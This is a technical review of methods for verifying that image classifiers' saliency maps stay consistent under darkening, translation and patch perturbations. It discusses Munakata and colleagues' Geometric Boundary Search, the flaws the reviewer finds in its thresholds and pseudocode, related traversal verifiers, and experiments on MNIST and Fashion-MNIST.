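Transforming an image's saliency map should give the same result as transforming the image and then computing its map. A ResNet-50 classifier violated this condition under flipping even though its training data included flipped images. Guo and colleagues used class activation maps, which have only 7 by 7 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so these maps show little about shifts of a pixel or two. Guo and colleagues made the condition a training penalty, whereas Munakata and colleagues use it as a property to verify.

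Munakata and colleagues write g̃(θ, map) for the expected map. Darkening should leave the map unchanged, and translation should shift it with the image. Both expectations would follow if these perturbations did not affect the class score. Suppose darkening never changed a class score, so that f_j(x − β) = f_j(x) for every image x (leaving aside pixels that hit zero). Taking the gradient of both sides shows that the map at the darkened image equals the map at the original. If whole-pixel shifts never changed the score, the same step would show that the map shifts with the image.

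For contrast, this argument gives a less intuitive result. If a score ignored contrast, so that f_j(c·x) = f_j(x), the gradient at c·x would be 1/c times the gradient at x. Halving the contrast should then double the map's values without changing its pattern, because each pixel varies over half the range and a unit change in brightness must change the score twice as much. Requiring an unchanged map would therefore penalise a classifier for handling contrast perfectly. Haze has the same effect, and the factor grows without limit as the haze thickens.

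| Change | Layers in front of the classifier | Expected map |
|---|---|---|
| Darkening by subtraction | exact | unchanged |
| Faint patch | exact | unchanged |
| Opaque patch | exact | no general rule |
| Translation | exact with interpolation | shifted with the image |
| Contrast or haze | exact on its own | same pattern, greater strength as contrast falls |
| Rotation | approximate | rotated with the image |
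| Camera motion, flat scene | approximate | warped with the image, except where new content enters |
| Blur from varying optics | approximate | no general rule |

For some changes, nobody can specify the expected map. Munakata and colleagues state their expectation for brightness and translation but not for patches. A faint patch leaves the object visible, so it is fair to require an unchanged map. An opaque patch over a dog's head removes the information in the covered pixels, so a good classifier should rely more on the legs and tail. The map should therefore move, but no formula determines how far or where. Similarly, blur removes fine detail, so a classifier that relied on the texture of fur has to rely on the outline instead. Turning a solid object around reveals surfaces that the original map did not cover.

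In these cases, the engineer can still verify a property of the score. Refaeli and colleagues require that the detector's score stay above its alarm threshold for every blur in the range, and that it never fall below its starting value as a fire grows stronger. The engineer can state both requirements without deciding which pixels should matter.

Even a well-defined expectation holds only for a limited range of perturbations. Guo and colleagues note that shrinking an image far enough changes what a person sees in it, and they choose their parameters to avoid such extremes. Translation is similarly limited by the frame. Once the object has moved out of the picture, so has the expected map, and a match between the expected and actual maps no longer means anything.

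### Attention inconsistency and attention robustness

With the expected map in place, Munakata and colleagues define the quantities to verify. The map for class j is the gradient of its score after an optional processing step, the filter:

map_j(x) = filter(∂f_j/∂x_1, …, ∂f_j/∂x_n)

Attention inconsistency is the distance between the actual and the expected map, summed over all classes:

ai(x; θ) = Σ_j dist( map_j(g(θ, x)), g̃(θ, map_j(x)) )

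A region η of the perturbation space satisfies attention robustness if the inconsistency never exceeds a threshold δ in it:

AR(x; η, δ): ai(x; θ) ≤ δ for every θ in η

The gradient in the first formula is with respect to the pixels of the perturbed image, even though the input of the combined network is θ.

The filter can be the identity (no processing), the absolute value, or an average over each pixel's 3 by 3 neighbourhood. A pixel whose gradient changes from +1 to −1 contributes a difference of 2 under the identity and 0 under the absolute value. Averaging makes the measure more tolerant of small displacements. For example, in a row of four pixels, the maps (0, 3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 0) have an L2 distance of 4.2. Averaging each pixel with its two neighbours changes the maps to (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1) and reduces the distance to 1.4.

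The distance can be the L1 or the L2 norm of the difference. The L2 norm gives less weight than the L1 norm to changes that spread over the whole image. If each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image changes by 0.1, the L2 distance is 2.8, the same as if a single pixel changed by 2.8. The L1 distance is 78.4 in the first case and 2.8 in the second. Munakata and colleagues used no filter, the L2 norm and δ = 3.0 in their experiments.

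For example, suppose a row of four pixels has the map (0, 3, 1, 0) for a single class, and the image shifts one pixel to the right. The expected map is then (0, 0, 3, 1). Suppose the actual map is (0, 2, 1, 0), so the classifier still responds most strongly to where the object used to be. The difference is (0, 2, −2, −1), and its L2 norm is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, so this map passes with δ = 3.0.

Doubling all the class scores keeps the classes in the same order, so the classifier returns the same label for every image. But it also doubles all gradients, which raises the distance to 6, and the map fails. Dividing the scores by a thousand would let almost any map pass. Similarly, expressing brightness on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides every gradient by 255. A fixed δ is therefore meaningful only relative to the scales of the scores and brightness values, and Munakata and colleagues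 give no derivation for the value 3.0.

The sum over classes adds to the problem, because a sum over 1,000 classes can be a hundred times as large as a sum over ten with no change in how well each map behaves. They say that their measure with the L2 norm coincides with Guo and colleagues' measure, but that one averages over images, labels and pixels.

Summing over classes does help, because a problem may first appear in the map of a class other than the predicted one. In the earlier example of an object pixel and a background pixel, darkening left the map for class 1 at (1, 0) but changed the map for class 2 from (0, 0) to (2, 2). A faint reflection was then enough to change the label. The inconsistency at that point is √8, or about 2.8, so the change is included in the measure but still falls below a threshold of 3.0.

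Setting δ separately for each image would solve the scale problem. The engineer adds up the lengths (L2 norms) of the original maps of all classes and sets δ to a fixed fraction of the total. Doubling the scores then doubles both the inconsistency and δ, so the verdict stays the same. In the four-pixel example, the original map has length √10, or 3.2, and the relative inconsistency is 3/3.2 = 0.95. A map that vanished completely would reach exactly 1, so this classifier does hardly better than one that has stopped responding to the image. In the two-pixel example, the original maps have a total length of 1, and the relative inconsistency is 2.8. A fraction of 0.5, for example, would reject both. The search method needs no change, because δ is still a constant for each image. Scaling δ this way doesn't protect against other changes to the scores that alter the maps but leave every probability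 the same.

A relative threshold still needs a justification from outside the network. Refaeli and colleagues set their alarm threshold from the false-alarm rate that operators accept, which they measured on recorded flights without fires. An engineer could collect perturbed images that still have the right label, record which of them fail when a second perturbation is added, and look for the value of δ that best separates the images that fail from the rest. Without such data, a proof of attention robustness shows that the map changed by less than δ, but not whether a change of that size is dangerous.

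A stable map doesn't imply a stable label, either. In the three-pixel classifier, the scores are ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₃), which are 1.5 and 1.1 for the original image. A patch that adds 0.5 to the third pixel raises the second score to 1.6 and changes the label. No neuron has switched, so both maps are unchanged and the inconsistency is zero. Engineers therefore have to verify classification robustness as well, and one version of the method by Munakata and colleagues looks for the range in which both properties hold.

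### Checking the original map

The main gap in the definition remains, because a classifier that responds to snow from the start can pass whatever the value of δ. Suppose a husky fills the first two pixels of a row, snow fills the other two, and the map is (0, 0, 3, 1). Translation doesn't expose the fault, since the snow moves with the dog. Normalisation doesn't help either, because the map changes as expected and there is no difference to normalise.

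Guo and colleagues hoped that training for consistent maps would also make the maps relevant, and in their examples it did concentrate them on the right regions. They chose this indirect approach because marking the relevant regions by hand in a large training set is laborious, and because annotators may disagree about which region shows, for instance, that a person is between 18 and 60. These are good reasons in training, but they matter much less in verification, where an engineer examines a limited number of typical images and the labels are usually objects with a visible edge.

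The extra check is to measure how much of the original map lies inside the object's outline O:

share = Σ_{i in O} |m_i| / Σ_i |m_i|

Here m is the map of the predicted class before any perturbation. For the husky, the share is 0. If the dog had filled the last two pixels, the share would be 1. Scaling the scores doesn't change the share, because the factor cancels. The share has to be compared with the object's size, because a uniform map gives a share of 0.5 to an object that fills half the picture. A share of 0.5 would be a poor result for that object but a good one for a small bird in a large sky.

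The two checks together give a guarantee that neither gives alone. Suppose that 90% of the original map lies on the object, and that a proof using absolute values and the L1 norm shows that the map changes by at most 10% of its original total. In the worst case, all of this change is new influence on the background. The influence on the object then stays at 0.9 while the total grows to 1.1, so at least 0.9/1.1, or about 82%, of the map remains on the object. This holds for darkening and for whole-pixel shifts, provided that the outline moves with the image and nothing leaves the frame.

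By the same arithmetic, if only 10% of a bad map lies on the object at the start, the proof guarantees that the share stays at or below 0.2/1.1, or about 18%, throughout the verified range.

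## Searching activation regions for the edge of the robust range

Munakata and colleagues can verify attention robustness exactly, even though the parameters vary continuously, because the parameter range splits into finitely many pieces that each need only a small calculation. These pieces are the activation regions of the combined network (perturbation layers plus classifier). The network's input is θ, so each region is a set of parameter values, which is an interval for one parameter and a convex polygon for two.

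### Checking a single region

Inside a region, every class score is a linear function of θ, so its derivative with respect to θ is constant. The central lemma of the method is that the saliency map, a gradient with respect to the pixels, is constant within the region too. Munakata and colleagues derive it by dividing one derivative by another:

∂f_j/∂x_i = (∂f_j/∂θ_s) / (∂x_i/∂θ_s)

This is valid for an image with a single pixel. When a parameter changes several pixels at once, the chain rule gives a sum,

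∂f_j/∂θ_s = Σ_i (∂f_j/∂x_i) · (∂x_i/∂θ_s),

and the total doesn't determine the individual terms. In the three-pixel classifier from earlier, the score of class 1 is x₁ + x₂ while its neuron is on, and darkening lowers each pixel at a rate of 1. The score therefore falls at a rate of 2, and the division gives a gradient of 2 for all three pixels. The actual map is (1, 1, 0). For a pixel that is already black, the denominator is zero and the division gives nothing at all.

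The lemma is true anyway, for a simpler reason. The combined network includes all the classifier's neurons, so if two parameter values lie in the same region, the images they produce switch the same classifier neurons on and off. Both images then lie in one activation region of the classifier itself, where the gradient is constant.

A small example in the paper's appendix uses this reasoning, although the paper doesn't present it as the proof. Darkening the three-pixel image (1, 0.5, 0.1) by 0.6 leaves (0.4, 0, 0). Only one of the three brightness neurons is on, while both classifier neurons are on. This pattern holds for every β between 0.5 and 1. Because both classifier neurons stay on, the two saliency maps remain (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) over the whole interval.

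If the perturbation should leave the map unchanged, as darkening should, the expected map is also constant. The attention inconsistency then has a single value throughout the region, so it only needs to be computed at one sample point.

Under translation, the actual map is still constant within a region, but the expected map moves. For example, if the original map is (0, 3, 1, 0), a shift of t pixels to the right gives the expected map (0, 3 − 3t, 1 + 2t, t). If the actual map is (0, 2, 1, 0) throughout a region from t = 0.1 to t = 1, the inconsistency is √(14t² − 6t + 1), which is 0.73 at t = 0.1, drops to 0.60 near t = 0.21 and rises to 3 at t = 1.

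This curve is convex, and so is the inconsistency in general, provided that the filter and the distance are convex and the expected map is linear in θ within the region. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends, so evaluating the inconsistency at both ends is enough to prove that it stays at or below δ. Its minimum may lie in the interior, so proving that the whole region violates the property, with the inconsistency above δ everywhere, requires a convex optimiser.

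With one parameter, comparing the values at "both ends" gives the maximum, as Munakata and colleagues say. With two, the region is a polygon, and the maximum may be at any of its corners. For example, the convex function |θ₁ − θ₂| equals 0 at two opposite corners of the unit square and 1 at the other two, so a verifier that checked only one pair of opposite corners could certify a region that fails. If one parameter is a shift and the other is darkening, the expected map depends only on the shift, so it is enough to check the smallest and largest shift in the polygon.

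The label is simpler to check. Within a region, the original label's score minus any other class's score is linear in θ. A linear program, which minimizes a linear function subject to linear inequalities, gives the exact minimum of this difference. If the minimum is above zero for every other class, the label stays the same throughout the region.

### An example with one classifier neuron

Consider an image with two pixels, of brightness 0.8 and 0.4, and a classifier with two classes:

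- score A = ReLU(x₁ − 0.3) + 0.2
- score B = 0.1

Darkening by β turns the pixels into ReLU(0.8 − β) and ReLU(0.4 − β), so the combined network has three neurons. The neuron for the second pixel switches off at β = 0.4. The classifier's neuron switches off when the first pixel falls to 0.3, which happens at β = 0.5. The neuron for the first pixel switches off at β = 0.8. These three points cut the range from 0 to 1 into four intervals.

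| β | Neurons that are on | Score A | Map of A | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | pixel 1, pixel 2, classifier | 0.7 − β | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | pixel 1, classifier | 0.7 − β | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | pixel 1 | 0.2 | (0, 0) | 1 |
| 0.8 to 1 | none | 0.2 | (0, 0) | 1 |

Score A never falls below 0.2 and score B is always 0.1, so the label is A throughout. The map of B is (0, 0) throughout and adds nothing to the inconsistency. With a threshold of δ = 0.5, the classifier satisfies classification robustness for the whole range but attention robustness only up to β = 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 the classifier's neuron has a sum of zero, and the gradient is undefined at that single point.)

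At β = 0.5 the first pixel still has brightness 0.3, so the image isn't black yet. From there on, the classifier returns A only because of the constant 0.2, as it would for any image whose first pixel is at or below 0.3. Crossing from one region into another doesn't always change the map. In the table, the map stays the same at the β = 0.4 crossing.

### Breadth-first search

With three neurons, the intervals can be found by hand. A real network has too many on/off patterns to list, and most of them correspond to no parameter value at all. A traversal method avoids listing them by starting from a region that certainly exists and moving from neighbour to neighbour. Munakata and colleagues describe a breadth-first version as their baseline:

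1. Compute the on/off pattern of the unperturbed image (θ = 0) and put it in a queue.
2. Take a pattern from the queue and construct its region. Each neuron contributes one linear inequality, which says that its sum is positive or negative, and together the inequalities describe a convex polytope.
3. For each neuron, flip its state in the pattern. Use a linear program to test whether the region contains a point where that neuron's sum is exactly zero. If it does, this neuron forms a face of the region, and the flipped pattern belongs to the region on the other side.
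4. Add the flipped pattern to the queue unless the search has already seen it.
5. Check the label and the saliency map in the current region, and record whether each property holds everywhere, nowhere or in part of it.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

In the example, the search starts in the interval from β = 0 to 0.4, where all three neurons are on. Flipping the neuron of pixel 2 requires β = 0.4, which is in the interval, so the search queues that pattern. Flipping the neuron of pixel 1 would require β = 0.8, and flipping the classifier's neuron would require β = 0.5, both outside the interval. The search finds the remaining two intervals in the same way and stops after four regions, although three neurons have eight combinations of on and off.

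The linear programs are small because their unknowns are the one or two parameters instead of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Munakata and colleagues skip some of these programs by evaluating each neuron at the corners of Θ. Within the current activation pattern, a neuron's sum is linear in θ, so if it is positive at all four corners of a rectangle, the neuron can't switch off anywhere inside and needs no linear program.

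A search that crosses every face eventually reaches every region that contains an allowed point, because a straight line from the original image to that point passes through a finite sequence of regions. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) uses this argument for label robustness. The same argument works in Θ if Θ is convex, for example a rectangle.

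The search depends on each face belonging to a single neuron. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) proves that two regions which share a full face differ in the state of exactly one neuron if the network's parameters are in general position, which has probability one when the weights are random. In the combined network, however, the pixel values act as biases, and an image with 784 pixels and only 256 brightness levels must contain equal pixels. Two pixels of brightness 0.5, for example, go black at the same β, so two neurons switch at once.

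If the linear program accepts any point on the face, the search can pass through intermediate patterns whose "region" is only the face. But k tied neurons have 2^k − 2 such patterns, over a million for 20 pixels. If the program requires a region with an interior, the search stops at the tie. An obvious remedy is to flip all tied neurons together. Munakata and colleagues' tool completes searches on real digits, so it presumably handles ties, but their pseudocode has no separate step for them.

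### A region that the pseudocode can lose

The order of steps 3 and 4 also matters. As printed, the pseudocode marks a flipped pattern as seen, then tests whether the current region has the corresponding face. If the test fails, the search drops the pattern but leaves the mark. In a network with several layers, that pattern can still be a neighbour of a later region, and the mark would make the search skip it there.

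A small example has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, which start at brightness 0.5 and 1, and one classifier neuron, n = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 0.25). Score A is x₂ and score B is 2n. As β rises from 0 to 1, the neuron is on until β = 0.25, off until β = 0.75, and then on again. The first pixel goes black at β = 0.5.

- The search starts in the interval from 0 to 0.25. It flips the neuron of the first pixel, which gives the pattern "pixel 1 off, n on". The search marks this pattern as seen, finds no face at β = 0.5 in the current interval, and drops it.
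- It continues to the interval from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to the one from 0.5 to 0.75.
- There it flips n, which again gives "pixel 1 off, n on". This is the correct pattern for the interval from 0.75 to 1, but it already has a mark, so the search skips it.

The search finds label A in the three intervals it visits, but it ends without visiting the last quarter of the range. The label is B beyond β = 0.83, so a verdict of "robust" would be wrong.

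The pseudocode for both the breadth-first search and the main method has this order of steps, though the released tool may not. A simple fix is to mark a pattern only after it passes the face test. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) gives a version of Jordan and colleagues' method that tests the face before queuing a pattern and marks the pattern only when it is taken from the queue.

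Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, also mark patterns early, but they test whether the flipped pattern has any region within the permitted range. The result doesn't depend on where the search came from, so a pattern that fails once can safely stay excluded. They restrict flips to one layer at a time because flipping a neuron in an early layer changes the inequalities of all later layers. In the example above, switching off the first pixel changes the sum of n from 0.25 − β to β − 0.75, so the flipped pattern belongs to a region at the other end of the range.

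### The outermost boundary

Breadth-first search visits every region of Θ, including those far from any change in the property. To describe a classifier's weaknesses, Munakata and colleagues argue, it is enough to know where the robust range ends, so they search for its outermost boundary. They define this as a set of regions with three properties:

- The search can reach each region from the origin without leaving regions that satisfy the property.
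- Each region contains some points that satisfy the property and some that do not.
- One of the regions contains the reachable point farthest from the origin.

With a single parameter, the outermost boundary is at the first failure, because the search can't get around it. In the example with one classifier neuron, the boundary for attention robustness is at β = 0.5. With two parameters, such as darkening and patch density, the search can go around a small area of failure, which Munakata and colleagues call an enclave. The outermost boundary encloses any such area, so not every point inside it is robust.

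Another weakness of the definition is that it measures a point's distance from the origin with the L2 norm of θ, which adds the squares of unlike quantities such as a brightness change and a shift. Expressing the shift in different units can therefore change which point is farthest.

The definition also fits darkening poorly because it requires a boundary region to contain both points that satisfy attention robustness and points that don't. Under darkening, the inconsistency is constant within each region, so either all of a region's points satisfy attention robustness or none do. The edge therefore always lies between two regions, and the outermost boundary is empty if the definition is read literally. This is why the search method needs a margin around the threshold.

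### Geometric Boundary Search

Munakata and colleagues call their main method Geometric Boundary Search (GBS). It constructs and checks regions as the breadth-first search does but chooses the next one differently. Each entry in its queue consists of a pattern, a status ("seeking" or "following") and a distance, which records how far the search has progressed along a straight line from the origin. GBS always takes the entry with the greatest distance, so it heads outward instead of spreading evenly.

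The search begins in the **Seeking** status. It queues the neighbours of every region that satisfies the property. If the line crosses a face, the search also updates the distance for the region behind that face.

When the search reaches a region that contains the edge or is close to it, it starts to follow the edge. It still checks each region it reaches, but it saves time by not queueing the neighbours of regions that satisfy the property and aren't close to the edge.

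In both statuses, the search goes no further past a region that clearly violates the property.

A search that only followed the first edge it met could circle an enclave and stop. To prevent this, GBS returns to seeking if it meets the line again farther from the origin than before. Suppose that darkening and patch density both range from 0 to 1 and that the line runs along the diagonal. The classifier fails in a small enclave around (0.3, 0.3) and wherever the two parameters sum to more than 1.4. The search hits the enclave at (0.25, 0.25), 0.35 from the origin. It follows the edge around and crosses the line again at (0.35, 0.35), 0.49 from the origin. Because this is farther out, the search resumes seeking and reaches the outer edge at (0.7, 0.7).

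A region counts as close to the edge if its lowest or highest inconsistency is within a margin w of δ. For the label, w is 0, because the gap between two scores changes continuously, so some region must contain the point where it reaches zero. For attention robustness, Munakata and colleagues used δ = 3.0 and w = 0.2, so the search follows regions whose lowest or highest inconsistency is between 2.8 and 3.2.

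The inconsistency can jump by more than that from one region to the next. In the example with one classifier neuron, it jumps from 0 to 1, so with δ = 0.5 and w = 0.2, none of the four regions counts as close to the edge. This doesn't matter with a single parameter. GBS visits the first two intervals, finds that the third violates the property, and stops before reaching the interval from 0.8 to 1. This locates the edge at exactly 0.5.

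With two parameters, a jump is a bigger problem. If the inconsistency jumps from 2.5 on one side of the edge to 3.5 on the other, neither region is within the margin. The search then queues no neighbours from either region and can stop following the edge there. A wide margin makes this less likely but adds regions unrelated to the edge. Munakata and colleagues found that 0.2 already made the search cover more regions than necessary. In the 2022 version of the paper, they concede that there are no clear criteria for choosing w.

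### What the search guarantees

The published version of the paper includes a theorem that GBS is sound and "conditionally complete" for finding the outermost boundary. Soundness means that the verdict for each region the search visits is exact. Conditional completeness means that GBS always explores the boundary if it exists and cuts Θ into two parts, one containing the origin and the other containing the diagonally opposite corner. Otherwise, GBS may miss boundaries, including those of enclaves. Munakata and colleagues present the theorem as a straightforward consequence of the exact checks within each region.

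The condition is reasonable for perturbations that damage an image steadily. If strong darkening, a dense patch and both together all cause failure, the edge runs from one side of the rectangle to another and separates the origin from the opposite corner. But if the classifier fails under strong darkening alone and under a dense patch alone, while the combination restores the label, the failures occupy two separate corners of the rectangle. The origin then remains connected to the opposite corner, so the theorem guarantees nothing about either failure.

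The theorem also sets no condition on w, although the pseudocode seems to need one because a jump across the margin can interrupt the trail. The completeness claim is therefore less secure for attention robustness under darkening than for the label.

The most important limitation of GBS is that it leaves many regions inside the edge it finds unchecked. In the example with the enclave around (0.3, 0.3), there could be a second enclave around (0.5, 0.1), away from the line, that the search might never enter. An engineer who sees the outer edge on a plot therefore can't conclude that every milder combination is safe.

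GBS does prove the property for all of Θ in one case, when it never comes close to an edge. It then never starts to follow one, and keeps queuing neighbours until it has visited every region, as breadth-first search does (assuming it loses none through early marking). This happens for the label whenever the whole of Θ is robust, and for attention robustness if the inconsistency stays below δ − w.

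An engineer who needs a guarantee should therefore set Θ to the range the application requires and check that the search finds no edge, or run the breadth-first version. Setting Θ much larger and finding the outermost boundary is more useful for comparing classifiers or learning which perturbation does the most damage.

### Searches for the nearest failure

Earlier traversal methods verify labels, and most look for the failure nearest to the original image. Jordan and colleagues introduced the idea with GeoCert, which finds the largest norm ball around an image in which the label stays the same. GeoCert keeps the faces at the frontier of the explored area in a queue, ordered by their distance from the image, and repeatedly takes the nearest one. If that face is a decision boundary, its distance is the exact radius of the ball. Otherwise, GeoCert enters the region behind the face and adds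 that region's faces to the queue.

GeoCert always processes the nearest face first, so everything closer than the current face is already known to be safe. It can therefore stop at any time and still return a valid lower bound on the radius. GBS lacks this advantage because it moves outward as fast as possible. For a safety argument, the distance to the nearest failure is arguably the more useful number, and the constant-gradient lemma is compatible with a GeoCert-style search in Θ that checks saliency maps instead of labels. Such a search would show that the map stays valid for every combination of darkening and patch within a given radius.

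GeoCert can be slow because it may search many regions and has to solve a convex program for each face whose distance it needs. For the L2 norm, this is a quadratic program, which is harder to solve than a linear one. Later researchers have reduced the work in different ways.

LayerCert, a method by Lim and colleagues, exploits the network's layers. The first layer cuts the input space into large regions, the second cuts each of these into smaller ones, and so on. LayerCert explores this hierarchy from the top down and moves only between regions that share a parent. Lim and colleagues prove that, with the same distance-based ordering, it solves fewer and smaller convex programs than GeoCert. The hierarchy also lets a fast approximate verifier examine a large region first. If the verifier rules out a decision boundary there, LayerCert discards the region and all the smaller regions inside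 it. A version for attention robustness would need approximate bounds on the gradient, which are harder to obtain than bounds on the scores.

Fromherz and colleagues avoid convex programs by computing the distance to the infinite plane that contains a face, rather than to the face itself. This takes little more than a dot product and runs in parallel on a graphics processor. The plane can be closer than the face, so the search may queue unnecessary regions, but it never misses one within the radius. However, if the nearest point on a decision boundary's plane lies outside the current region and still has the original label, the method can't determine whether the real boundary lies within the radius, so it returns "unknown".

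The comparison between the projection method and GeoCert used 100 images per network, with a limit of two minutes per image and an L2 radius of 0.25. On an MNIST network with three layers of 20 neurons, the projection method took a median of 0.012 seconds and settled 95 images, returned "unknown" for four and timed out on one. GeoCert took a median of 11 seconds and settled 91. With nine layers of 20 neurons, the projection method took 7.4 seconds and settled 60 images, while GeoCert settled 20 and timed out on the other 80. Six more layers made the projection method about 600 times slower, so even with faster steps, the search slows sharply as the number of regions grows.

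The speed-up might be smaller for attention robustness, because linear programs with one or two unknowns are already quick to solve. But another of their optimizations should still help. The first layer's inequalities are the same in every region, so a verifier can compute them once and reuse them. That layer alone has one neuron per pixel in the combined network.

The method of Xu and colleagues is closest in purpose to the search for attention robustness. They present traversal as a general framework that lets the user choose what to check in each region, and they prove that their layered breadth-first search visits every region that overlaps a given convex range. Before each stage, they discard the neurons that can't switch within that range. If T of the M neurons in a single layer remain, the worst-case number of patterns falls from 2^M to 2^T, and the actual number can be far lower.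 One of their small networks, with two inputs and a single layer of 20 neurons, has 91 regions out of about a million conceivable patterns.

One property that Xu and colleagues check is monotonicity, which means that the output only rises, or only falls, as a given input increases. Within a region, this depends on the sign of one component of the gradient, so they were already verifying a property of the gradient region by region, using the network's original inputs. Munakata and colleagues extended the approach to the whole saliency map and to a search over perturbation parameters.

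## What the exact search found and what it costs

Munakata and colleagues tested Geometric Boundary Search (GBS) on twelve classifiers, six for MNIST and six for Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. The four smallest sizes are fully connected, with 100, 200, 400 and 800 neurons in 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers respectively. The two largest, with 2,028 and 14,824 neurons, each have two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The perturbation layers in front of each classifier add 1,568 neurons, which make up 94% of the smallest combined network.

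The experiments used ten images from the end of each dataset, none of them seen in training, and applied three pairs of perturbations: brightness with a patch, translation with a patch, and translation with brightness. This gave 60 runs for each network size and search variant. Each run was limited to two hours, four processor threads and 30 GiB of memory.

One variant searches for the edge of the range in which the label holds, another for the edge of the range in which attention robustness holds (with δ = 3.0 and a margin of 0.2), and a third for the edge of the range in which both hold. The breadth-first baseline has results only for the two smallest sizes. Each cell below gives the number of runs with each outcome, in this order: robust / not robust / timed out / out of memory.

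| Classifier neurons | Breadth-first | Label edge | Attention edge | Edge for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 / 22 / 25 / 0 | 16 / 44 / 0 / 0 | 14 / 35 / 11 / 0 | 14 / 41 / 5 / 0 |
| 200 | 11 / 15 / 34 / 0 | 17 / 43 / 0 / 0 | 19 / 27 / 14 / 0 | 19 / 33 / 8 / 0 |
| 400 | – | 14 / 46 / 0 / 0 | 30 / 13 / 17 / 0 | 30 / 14 / 16 / 0 |
| 800 | – | 17 / 43 / 0 / 0 | 28 / 3 / 28 / 1 | 28 / 6 / 26 / 0 |
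| 2,028 | – | 16 / 44 / 0 / 0 | 15 / 4 / 33 / 8 | 15 / 8 / 32 / 5 |
| 14,824 | – | 4 / 0 / 0 / 56 | 4 / 0 / 0 / 56 | 4 / 0 / 0 / 56 |

The label search finished all 300 runs on classifiers of up to 2,028 neurons. The attention search failed to finish 11 of 60 runs at 100 neurons and 41 of 60 at 2,028. At 14,824 neurons, every variant ran out of memory in 56 of 60 runs. The largest size at which most runs finished was 2,028 neurons for labels and 800 for saliency maps (31 of 60 runs), although Munakata and colleagues say they used the largest networks in any evaluation of a traversal method.

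Searching for the edge saves time over visiting every region. At 200 neurons, the breadth-first baseline timed out in 34 runs and the combined search in 8.

### What each verdict proves

"Not robust" is the easiest verdict to interpret. It means the search found at least one region of parameter values where the property fails, and the failure is real because the check within a region is exact. The verdict doesn't show how serious the failure is. The description of the experiments doesn't give the width of Θ, so the label changes in about three quarters of the runs may occur under mild darkening or near-total darkness.

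A search that times out gives no verdict for Θ as a whole, though the regions it visited before the limit still have exact verdicts. A run counts as "not robust" only after the search has explored the whole edge, so a timed-out run may already have found regions that violate the property. Timeouts therefore explain part of the fall in "not robust" attention verdicts from 35 at 100 neurons to 3 at 800.

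"Robust" means that every region the search explored satisfies the property. For the label, this proves the property for all of Θ, because a label search that meets no edge visits every region (again assuming that early marking doesn't make it miss any). The 16 robust label runs at 2,028 neurons are the strongest positive result in the table, since each covers every combination of two continuous perturbations.

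A "robust" result from the combined search can't always mean that both properties hold throughout Θ. At 400 neurons, the label search found a label change in 46 of 60 runs, so the label never changes in at most 14. But the combined search returned "robust" in 30 runs. If both searches covered the same Θ, the label changes somewhere in it in at least 16 of those 30 runs. The same subtraction gives at least 11 such runs at 800 neurons and at least 2 at 200.

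Munakata and colleagues don't discuss this mismatch, which has several possible causes. A search can start to follow an edge when the inconsistency comes within the margin, say at 2.9, and then stop queueing neighbours without ever finding a violation. Early marking can also make it lose regions. Or the tool may classify a combined run by its attention result alone, which would explain why the "robust" counts in the last two columns are identical at every size. An engineer shouldn't treat a "robust" verdict from these two variants as a proof for the whole range without checking that the search covered it.

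### Why more runs pass at 400 neurons than at 100

The number of "robust" attention verdicts rises from 14 at 100 neurons to 30 at 400. Timeouts can't account for this, because even if all 11 unfinished runs at 100 neurons had turned out robust, the total would be only 25. The label counts stay between 14 and 17, so the larger classifiers don't seem to be more robust in general either.

A likely explanation, which is an inference and not a finding of the paper, is that δ is fixed at 3.0 while gradient sizes differ between networks. Inside an activation region, the gradient is a product of one weight matrix per layer, so it can be much larger or smaller in a network with eight layers than in one with two. For each class, the distance between the actual and expected maps can't exceed the sum of their lengths. If the maps of all ten classes have a total length of at most 1.5 throughout Θ, the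 inconsistency never exceeds 3.0, and the classifier passes even if its maps are unrelated to the object.

Munakata and colleagues don't report the lengths of the maps, so readers can't check this from the table. Repeating the runs with a threshold proportional to the length of the original maps would settle it.

The combined search casts some doubt on this explanation. If the gradients were small, the inconsistency would never come near the threshold, so the search would cover all of Θ and find the label changes that the label search found. It didn't report them in at least 16 runs. Small gradients can therefore be the full explanation only if the tool counted combined runs by their attention result. Otherwise, some of the 30 passes probably come from searches that stopped early.

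Chance may also play a part. There is only one classifier per size and dataset, and the 60 runs use just 20 images, three times each. The paper also doesn't report the classifiers' accuracy, so the deeper ones may have learned the task better or worse than the others.

### Why the cost grows

The label search and the attention search work on the same combined network, with the same activation regions in Θ. At 100 neurons, the label search never timed out, while the attention search timed out in 11 runs. The attention search visits more of the regions, which can explain the difference. Munakata and colleagues give two reasons why it visits more. It found more images robust, which meant more regions to search, and the margin of 0.2 made it explore a wide band around the edge. Requiring the label to hold as well reduced the timeouts from 11 to 5, presumably because the search then also stops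 at label changes.

The 2022 version of the paper analyses running time in more detail. Among the runs that finished, Munakata and colleagues found that time correlates strongly with the number of regions visited and even more strongly with the number of face checks, the linear programs that test whether flipping a neuron leads to a neighbouring region. A region may need one check for every neuron that could switch, and each check can involve one inequality per neuron. The work per region therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of neurons, and the total work grows faster if the number of regions also increases.

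How fast the number of regions grows is less clear. The theoretical maximum is exponential in the number of layers, but Hanin and Rolnick proved a much lower bound on the average for networks with random weights. Per unit of volume, a network with N neurons and n inputs has on average at most

(T·N)ⁿ / n!

regions, where T is a constant that depends on the sizes of the gradients and the spread of the biases. This holds when N is at least n, and for smaller networks the bound is 2^N. Depth doesn't appear in the formula, although it can influence T.

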